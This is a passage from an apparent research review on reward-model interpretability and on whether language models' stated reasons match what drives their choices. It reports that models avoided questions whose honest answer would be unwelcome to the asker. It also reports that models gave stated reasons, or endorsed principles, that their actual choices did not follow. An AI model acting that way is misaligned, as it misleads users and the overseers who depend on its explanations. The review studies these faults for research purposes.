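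Even without the swaps, these contributions explain a particular preference poorly, because they hardly vary from pair to pair. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs, whether the pairs concerned helpfulness, safety or correctness.

Larger tests on ordinary language models have given mixed results. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that direct contributions agreed strongly with the effects of removing individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention part. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which calculates contributions differently, reports a rank correlation of only 0.39 across 1,024 heads. It attributes this to some 900 heads with almost no effect, whose ranking is mostly noise. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero and could explain ArmoRM's average, but it wouldn't by itself produce −0.445.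 Nadaf's experiment is a good reason to check contributions against interventions, but it is too small to show how often they disagree.

### A sum over learned features

A list of network parts also doesn't tell a reader what the model rewarded. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features in human choices, can split the hidden state into more meaningful pieces:

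h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Here dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i and fᵢ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given text. Feature i contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the score. The sum is approximate because the autoencoder loses some information.

If the features come from the last hidden state, w · dᵢ is also how much the score rises when feature i becomes one unit more active, apart from the rescaling step. If they come from an earlier layer, the remaining layers can amplify, reverse or cancel the change, so the formula no longer gives its effect on the score.

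*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by discarding the remaining layers. Its model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model, adds an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, and learns one weight per feature from human comparisons. In the larger version, each score is a weighted sum of at most 192 active features out of 65,536. Doubling a feature's weight doubles its contribution and leaves the others unchanged. The explanation therefore describes the actual computation, but only from the features onward. GPT-4o writes the features' names after reading passages on which each feature is active, and these names may be inaccurate, as with the concepts in Steerling-8B.

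### Testing attributions on features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) compared Shapley values for such features with the effects of changing them. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model, instead of a reward model. They trained a *probe*, here a weighted sum of features from the model's seventh layer, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then increased 116 features one at a time and measured how much more the language model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

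| Rank correlation with measured effects | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.26 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Probe weights | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.41 |

The Shapley values gave some idea of which features mattered, and the plain weights gave some idea of whether features pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful", but neither gave both.

Much of the failure on direction probably comes from averaging. As in any linear model, each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its level and its average level. Suppose a feature with a weight of 2 is at level 1 in half the reviews and 0 in the rest. Its Shapley values are +1 and −1, which average to zero, and the same happens if its weight is −2. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged signed values over 2,000 reviews and took the baseline from 100 others, so the sign of a feature's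 average Shapley value depended largely on which reviews happened to be in each sample. Shapley values for single reviews don't have this problem, and among the features active in a review, their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.14, which is better but still weak.

Integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method didn't do clearly better. When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The methods also explain the probe, while the test changes the language model. The probe was right about 76% of the time, and it may have relied on features that correlate with sentiment but don't affect the model's next word.

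A larger study casts doubt on probe weights too. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested four combinations of language model and autoencoder on eleven tasks. When they switched off single features, changes predicted from a probe had the right sign in only 17–35% of the cases where this had any effect. Predictions from the model's *gradient*, the slope of its output as the hidden state changes, had the right sign in 91–97% of them. Some of the probe's failures occur because it reads features only at the last word, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier. Xie and Al-Moubayed changed features only at the last word in their main test, which may be why probe weights did better there.

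Guo and colleagues also prove that correlations measured on natural text cannot in general determine an intervention's effect, because the intervention may move the hidden state in a direction in which it never varies on such text. In one of their examples, a language model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed that rate, but switching off the feature it ranked 23rd raised the rate to 40.3%.

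Anyone with a reward model's weights can calculate its gradient in a single backward pass. If the features come from an earlier layer, the gradient probably predicts the effects of small feature changes better than the readout weights do, but its predictions for large changes still need to be checked against real interventions.

### Named objectives and experts

Developers can build a reward model from parts with intended meanings instead of searching for features afterwards. ArmoRM (2024) has 19 outputs, trained on labelled ratings for objectives such as helpfulness and safety, and a small network that weights the outputs according to the prompt. The labels are expensive, and Zhang and colleagues point out that each objective's score is still opaque.

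An easier option is to add features that a program can measure. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave text-based reward models four such features: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses, and how closely it matches the prompt. The best model's AUC rose to 0.84, from a baseline below 0.74. But the text already contains information about length and toxicity, so the weights on the named features are as hard to interpret as those in Katz and colleagues' driving reward.

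*Mixture-of-experts* reward models can do without labels. They have several scoring heads, called experts, and a *router* that decides from the prompt how much weight each one gets:

r(x, y) = π₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, πₖ the weight on expert k and rₖ its score. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that ordinary training gives the experts almost equal weights and nearly identical behaviour. They added penalties that favour putting most of the weight on a few experts and making the experts differ. On questions from four broad subject areas, 85% of the prompts that the router sent most strongly to an expert then came from that expert's main area, compared with 61% without the penalties. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

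They also tested the experts by intervention. For each of 40 attributes, such as clarity or creativity, they found the expert most associated with it and raised that expert's weight. Giving that expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the choices that had been wrong for that attribute. The experts' associations therefore predicted the effect of changing the weights inside the model, which goes beyond matching familiar data. But raising the weights of randomly chosen experts also changed many choices, so the associations explain only some of the effect.

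### Why routing weights mislead

A routing weight is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it can't explain by itself why one of them won. Suppose someone asks how to store leftover rice. Response A warns about food poisoning, and response B is charming but careless:

| Expert | Routing weight | Score for A | Score for B | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.80 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
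| Safety | 0.15 | 4 | −2 | +0.9 |
| Style | 0.05 | 0 | 8 | −0.4 |
| Total | 1 | | | +0.5 |

The safety expert determines the choice between the responses. The cooking expert has by far the most weight but no effect on the choice, and the style expert separates the responses most sharply but has too little weight to matter much.

In a companion paper, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, call the last column the *contribution contrast*:

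Δcₖ = πₖ(x) [rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)]

An expert's contrast is the same kind of quantity as a feature's contribution for the delivery robot, and the contrasts add up to the margin. To describe an expert, a language model is shown the ten pairs on which that expert's contrast is largest and asked what the pairs have in common.

On a set of Reddit comparisons, the researchers chose each expert's top pairs from the same model in three ways. The expert preferred the same response as the whole model in 93% of the pairs chosen by contribution contrast, compared with 86% of those chosen by the difference in the expert's scores and 78% of those chosen by routing weight. Some of this advantage is built into the method, because an expert with a large effect on the total score difference will usually prefer the same response as the model. Removing the expert is a tougher test, and it gave similar results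 for all three methods. The model's choice changed in 7.9% of the pairs chosen by contrast, 7.5% by score difference and 8.3% by routing weight. A low rate doesn't make the contrasts wrong, because an expert can contribute half of a large margin even if the model would prefer the same response without it.

The contrasts describe how the model combines its experts' scores, but the verbal descriptions match the model less closely. On new pairs, the correlation between an expert's contrast and a language model's judgment of whether the pair fitted the description was 0.36 on one data set and 0.42 on the other. For SARM's features, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.16.

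### Adding and removing the stated reason

*RewardExplainer* starts from the words and tests them directly. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to read two responses and propose behaviours that made a particular reward model prefer one of them, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. To check a proposed reason, a second language model rewrites both responses:

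1. It adds the behaviour to the losing response, whose score should rise.
2. It removes the behaviour from the winning response, whose score should fall.

Further training uses reasons that pass both tests as good examples and reasons that fail as bad ones, so the explainer learns from how the reward model responds.

After this training, 38–48% of the reasons passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without special training, 35–38% of GPT-4o's reasons passed, as did 19–23% of those from an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, a quarter would pass. The training helped, but more than half of the explainer's reasons still failed.

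The same reasons do far better on the easier test of predicting which response a reward model prefers. With the best explainer for one reward model, they were enough to predict the preferred response in 92% of cases, although only 48% of the reasons passed both rewriting tests. So an explanation can identify the preferred response while naming a behaviour that doesn't affect the score as claimed.

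The rewriting tests reach the middle level of faithfulness, where an explanation has to predict the effect of changing the input. They check only the direction of the change in score, so a behaviour that changes the score by only a hundredth of a point can pass. They also depend on rewrites that change nothing else. If the rewriting model corrects spelling while adding a friendly greeting, the test may attribute the effect of the spelling to the greeting. *RATE*, a method for measuring how much a reward model responds to an attribute, deals with such side effects by rewriting twice. It removes the greeting from a response, adds it back to the result, and compares the two rewritten versions, which should both have the corrected spelling.

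He and colleagues also used the explainer on 50 pairs to look for faults in one reward model. They found six suspect preferences, including ones for padding and for polished, prestigious wording. They added these features to rejected responses and retrained the model to keep rejecting those responses. Its score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations.

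### Recovering preferences that researchers planted

None of these experiments could compare an explanation with the true reasons, because nobody knows what they are. Researchers can get around this by planting preferences of their own. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, did so for a method that separates what a population of users has in common from what is particular to each one. Using Skywork's last hidden state, it gives user u the reward

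r_u = h · V(w̄ + δ_u)

where the columns of V are a few shared directions, w̄ is a set of weights common to everyone and δ_u is one user's departure from it.

The columns of V have no individual meaning, because replacing columns a and b with a + b and a − b, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves every score unchanged. Calling a column "honesty" would therefore explain nothing, and Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the combined directions, Vw̄ for the population and V(w̄ + δ_u) for a user.

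They created 60 artificial users who liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. On new comparisons, the direction recovered for each user predicted that user's choices 91% of the time, against 52% for a single direction shared by everyone. A stricter test checked whether each recovered direction was closer to that user's planted direction than to any other user's. The method passed this test for only about half the users, even though the planted preferences had exactly the form that it assumes, as with the artificial rewards used to test Obj-Disco.

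On two sets of real people's choices, the individual terms did not reliably improve prediction. A shortage of data doesn't fully explain this, because when Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the hidden states from one of these data sets, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences between the users may be weaker, or may not take the form of a direction in Skywork's hidden state. For real users, then, there is only the lowest level of evidence, a match between predicted and actual choices, and all of it comes from the shared direction.

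That shared direction is almost perpendicular to Skywork's own weights w, with a cosine of 0.05 on one data set. Yet the scores the two produced had a correlation of 0.75. This is a more extreme case of Dawes's point that very different weights can give similar rankings.

Naming a direction adds another uncertainty. A common way to find a direction for a concept is to have a language model write pairs of texts that differ in that concept, then average the differences between their hidden states. When Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions, the cosine similarity between the two resulting directions for a concept averaged 0.67 across six concepts. For repetition it was −0.25, though both sets of texts looked correct. Two auditors using texts from different models could therefore disagree about whether a reward model favours or penalises repetition.

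## Do the reasons a language model gives match what drives its choices?

Unlike most reward models, a chatbot can answer questions about its choices. If someone asks why it preferred one delivery to another, it will name a feature or even list weights. Such a *stated reason* is the easiest explanation to get, and it usually sounds plausible because language models learned to write from a vast number of human explanations. Several recent studies test whether stated reasons are also faithful.

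### Comparing reports with choices

In most of these studies, a model chooses between many pairs of options that differ on a few listed features, and researchers fit an additive surrogate to the choices to estimate each feature's weight. They also ask the model for its weights, or for the feature that mattered most, and compare its answer with the estimated weights.

If the model answers with a list of weights, the usual measure is the correlation between those weights and the ones that describe its choices. The delivery robot's weights in canonical form are 0.42 for time, 0.33 for clearance, 0.17 for noise and 0.08 for battery. A chatbot that made the same choices and reported weights of 40, 35, 15 and 10 would get a correlation of 0.99. Reporting 80, 70, 30 and 20 would give the same correlation, because correlation ignores scale.

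If the model names a single feature as its reason, researchers compare it with the feature that contributes most in favour of the chosen option. When the model chooses delivery A over delivery B, the feature that contributes most in favour of A is clearance, at +4. Time's contribution, −5, is larger in size but counts against A.

When a stated reason doesn't match the surrogate, either one may be wrong. The sum, for example, predicted every choice the strict-order robot made but misdescribed how the robot chose.

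### Preferences that nobody could guess

When a model picks the larger flat and gives size as the reason, its explanation may reflect common knowledge that most people like space rather than what drove its choice. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models random preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. Each option had five features, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

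The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate how heavily the models were weighting each feature. In separate conversations, they showed the models further pairs and asked them to report only these weights. Because the conversations were separate, a model couldn't infer the weights by rereading its choices.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use with the random weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
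| Reported weights with weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same, but with reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights with weights in use, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row rules out common sense as an explanation, because the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, gave reports that were close to useless. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested the models on the other half.

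These correlations are impressive for a skill that the first round of training never targeted, but the model's reports are still often wrong. If reports and weights both followed normal distributions centred on zero, a report would have the right sign about 68% of the time at a correlation of 0.54. The model would be wrong in nearly one case in three about, for example, whether Macbeth prefers high ceilings to low ones. At a correlation of 0.75, the sign would be right about 77% of the time. The best published correlation for people on this kind of task is about 0.80.

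Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. When choosing for 100 new characters, such as a cereal for Jean Valjean, the models had to rely on their own assumptions. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The improvement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense can guide both the choice and the report when the preferences aren't random. Some of the gain might also come from learning to use the scale, such as giving a negative number to a feature the character dislikes.

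### Is this introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact about Macbeth in the model, such as that he dislikes high ceilings, and the model may recall it as it recalls the capital of France.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, and the model must represent those states as its own instead of just reacting to them. They consider the experiment with random weights the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, and think it handles the first condition well. The second condition remains open because the model might be reporting a stored fact.

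Their caution comes partly from other experiments in which the task turned out to be easier than it looked. In one, language models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input text did at least as well, so the models may not have used any information about their own hidden states.

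*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable reading. It cites an experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking using only a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking, which the paper takes as a sign that an introspective mechanism is at least partly responsible. With only one vector added, the model is unlikely to have memorised its risk-seeking as a separate fact, but the vector might push it towards both risky choices and the word "risky" without any introspection.

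For a faithful explanation, it matters more whether a model's report would change if its preference did than whether the report is called "introspection". In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report *grounded* if the process it describes helped to cause it. A report can be accurate without being grounded, because the model could have learned the right answer separately.

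Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals they could examine. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose by the random weights long before it learned to report accurately. At an early checkpoint, its choices fitted the weights well (0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although training had never included a report. Smaller models learned to choose almost as well, but their reports never became accurate. For two of them, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, and the researchers can't explain why.

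How well a model reports a preference seems to depend on where the network stores it. The 14-billion-parameter model's reports of its preferences were poor when training could alter all 40 of its layers, but much better when training could alter only the first 10, 15 or 20. Perhaps the parts that put information into words can use a preference only if earlier layers hold it.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models in which both models chose accurately but only one reported accurately. They used integrated gradients to score how much each part of a model's newly trained weights mattered for choosing and for reporting. The two sets of scores were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate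 reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the trained behaviour.

This is good evidence that their reports draw on the same stored preference as their choices. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong. Every model with accurate reports in this comparison was also built on the later checkpoint, so other effects of longer training could explain part of the difference.

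### Naming the main reason

Most preferences of interest are ones that models already have, rather than random ones that researchers have just installed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested such preferences in four models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four features, and each was better than its rival on at least one. The model replied with its choice and the most important feature, for example "A. Safety."

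For each model, setting and topic, they fitted an additive surrogate to the choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are −1, 0 or 1 for low, medium or high, and feature i contributes βᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ). On 100 new problems, the surrogates predicted 80.4% of choices, compared with 69.2% for a sum with equal weights. The feature that contributed most to the predicted choice matched the model's stated reason in only 61.0% of cases. When the model scored how decisive each feature was instead of naming one, the match rate was almost the same (61.3%).

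The difference between 80.4% and 61.0% exaggerates the problem. When the surrogate predicted the wrong choice, its top feature favoured the option the model had rejected, so no sensible stated reason could match it. If none of those cases matched, the stated reason matched the surrogate's top feature in about 76% of the cases it predicted correctly.

But much of the 76% could be due to chance, because the chosen option is often better on only one or two features. If the levels were random and the model weighted all features equally, naming a favourable feature at random would match the top one about 61% of the time. The stated reasons therefore contain some information about what counted most, but not much.

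Some mismatches involve features that contribute almost equally. If clearance adds 4 points and noise adds 3.9, naming noise is hardly a mistake. In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions to the chosen option were closest together, the stated reason differed from the top feature 42.0% of the time. In the quarter where they were furthest apart, it still differed 11.0% of the time, even though many of those cases probably had only one feature favouring the choice, and so only one sensible answer.

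Freedman and Toni also tested which account was better in 314 cases where the two disagreed. They removed one feature from both options and asked the model again. Removing the surrogate's top feature changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the feature the model stated changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the feature to "medium" for both options, which leaves a more natural question, the choice changed in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively.

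When the surrogate and the model's stated reason disagree, the surrogate is usually the better guide to what would change the model's choice. The stated feature may still have had some influence, but a figure of 31% or 36% doesn't prove it, because the models often changed their answers anyway. When the researchers repeated a problem, sometimes with the options or features reordered, two answers agreed only 73% of the time. This inconsistency inflates the results for both features, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

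The removals also support the decomposition, because an additive model fitted only to past choices correctly identified features whose removal would matter. A more flexible surrogate, which could treat each combination of differences separately, predicted 80.6% of choices, hardly better than the additive model. The two agreed on the top feature about 93% of the time, so there is little sign that interactions between features caused many of the mismatches. However, these problems had four labelled features, and an additive model may fit worse when a language model reads ordinary text.

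Freedman and Toni replaced one feature of the drugs with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named this replacement in at most 0.3% of cases, and it was the surrogate's top feature in at most 1.6%, so neither the models nor the surrogates were picking features arbitrarily.

Extended reasoning improved the match for three of the four models on every topic. It made the match worse for the fourth, Ministral-3-14B, whose choices also became harder to predict.

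### Explanations that help someone predict

A stated reason can miss the top feature and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps someone else to predict what the model will do. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
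2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar case that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case.
3. The predictor tries again after reading the explanation.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

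gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. Most of the predictors' errors remained, and randomness in the models' answers accounts for only some of them. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for a predictor given the model's own explanations.

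Despite the average gain, in 5–15% of cases all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Moral dilemmas, where people may well most want to know a model's real reasons, had the lowest average gain of any subject, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes.

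A helpful explanation doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families tested, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
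| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. They are probably right, since even the Gemma models showed an advantage, and those models have no written reasoning to draw on when they explain their answers. But explanations from other models provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was apparently what any capable model would say in defence of the same answer.

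These results are compatible with Freedman and Toni's, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose the delivery robot says that it preferred A to B because A was quiet. This answer fails a test of which feature contributed most, since clearance counted for twice as much. It still helps someone predict that the robot would no longer prefer A if A became loud. Mayne and colleagues also let models explain themselves at length, while Freedman and Toni allowed only one feature. Full explanations can therefore improve predictions on average even if models often misjudge which feature mattered most.

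### General principles and particular choices

GPT-5.2 justified its choice with a general principle and then broke it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for this pattern more systematically. They borrowed the economists' distinction between *stated preferences*, which people report, and *revealed preferences*, which their choices imply. They asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then gave them specific cases. After saying whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, for example, a model had to choose "she" or "he" for an engineer who walks into a room. The measure of deviation is

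D = |P(follows the principle in specific cases) − P(endorses it in general)|

A model that always endorses a principle but follows it in six out of ten cases has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Not all of this is inconsistency. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the specific cases involves sacrificing two. Someone can reasonably accept the first trade and refuse the second. General priorities are also vague in the same way as the robot's weights, which depend on the range of values considered. A customer who says time matters more than noise hasn't said whether saving one minute is worth a loud delivery.

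The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each model. One ranking came from asking the model which of two values should take priority, and the other from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When both parts forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at only about 0.2. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" in the first part raised the correlation to about 0.7, probably because the model no longer had to choose between values it ranked about equally. For many models, allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below, because the models then made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

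*Mind the Gap* also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. For many models, including all of the Claude models tested, this made their choices match the ranking less closely. A reminder should not have that effect if the ranking described what guides the choices.

Another objection is that a model's answer to an imaginary dilemma has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) that such answers aren't revealed preferences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then perform the chosen one. For tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, the models picked the shorter version more often than they did for creative tasks of similar length.

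In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and Wang and colleagues estimated how much each of 15 features affected the choice. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The estimated effect was −310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one without this feature only about 14% of the time. A model could have this preference and still sincerely describe itself as honest, because the preference affects which questions it answers, not what it says in reply. However, the features were labels that models assigned to existing questions, and the models doing the labeling agreed only moderately. Something else about those questions may explain why models avoided them. It is also an assumption that having to do a task gives a model a stake in the choice, as it would for a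 person.

### What people say they want and what they reward

People's stated priorities can be poor guides to their choices too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) using PRISM, a public data set. The 1,396 people in PRISM first rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, creative, safe and so on, then talked to several chatbots and rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100.

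The researchers measured 12 features of each response's text and estimated how each one affected ratings, comparing only responses to the same prompt. The survey had asked about seven qualities, and seven of the text features were meant to capture them. Caution phrases, for example, stood for safety. To test whether people rewarded what they said they valued, Chen and colleagues let each feature's weight depend on the person's stated priority:

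weight of feature k for person i = βₖ + γₖ × (stated importance of k to person i)

If people's priorities guided their ratings, γ should be positive. It averaged 0.09 rating points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.30). The strongest feature was length, which the survey had never mentioned. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised a rating by 5.56 points, and refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14.

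A count of caution phrases may not really measure safety, so a mismatch between that count and people's stated preferences doesn't necessarily mean they don't know what they want. Chen and colleagues also measured how safe, creative or factual other participants had found each chatbot. With this measure, the average γ was 0.85 (p < 0.001). For example, people who cared more about creativity gave relatively higher ratings to chatbots that others considered creative. These perceptions were averaged over many people and covered only 21 chatbots, which may partly explain why they worked better. Even so, much of the apparent gap between what people said they wanted and what they chose came from comparing an abstract word, such as "safety", with a concrete property of the text, such as the number of caution phrases.

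The reasons people gave for particular choices were also closely related to how well people thought the response did on the quality in question, and hardly at all to the measured text features. Longer responses struck people as more factual, so someone who says they chose a response because it was informative may be describing their impression correctly without knowing that its length helped create it.

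Specific requests were more revealing than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Going from no such requests to one in every conversation would reduce the effect of length by about 3.5 points. But none of this information helped much to predict individual choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve that figure, and adding their written feedback raised it by only 0.13 percentage points.

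These results do not show that GPT-4o knows its preferences better than people know theirs. Plunkett and colleagues gave their models a short list of labelled numbers, and people have matched or beaten the models' accuracy on that kind of task, whereas the participants in PRISM had to form their own impressions from pages of text. A language model judging the same responses might also say it valued accuracy while rewarding length. A reward model trained on the participants' ratings could learn to reward length even though no participant had listed it as a priority.
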